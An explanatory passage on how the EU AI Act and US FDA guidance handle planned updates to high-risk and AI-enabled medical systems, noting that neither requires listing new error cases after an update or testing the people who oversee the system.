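The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations. The instructions must also describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned when it first assessed the system's compliance with the Act. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose requires a new assessment.

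Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't explicitly require these people to retrain after each update, but a regulator could reasonably argue that an overseer whose mental model is badly out of date no longer has the necessary competence.

When the Act was adopted in 2024, most of its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

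The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. Congress authorised these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then release an update that follows the plan without submitting a new application.

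The law allows the agency to require any labelling that people need to use the device safely as it changes. The agency's non-binding guidance recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may affect its performance, and revising the labelling when a change takes effect.

Neither the Act nor the guidance specifically requires anyone to list the kinds of cases where an update has introduced new errors, or to test the people who oversee the system. A manufacturer could correctly report a successor's average accuracy and still leave the doctor unaware that she should start checking its predictions for elderly patients.
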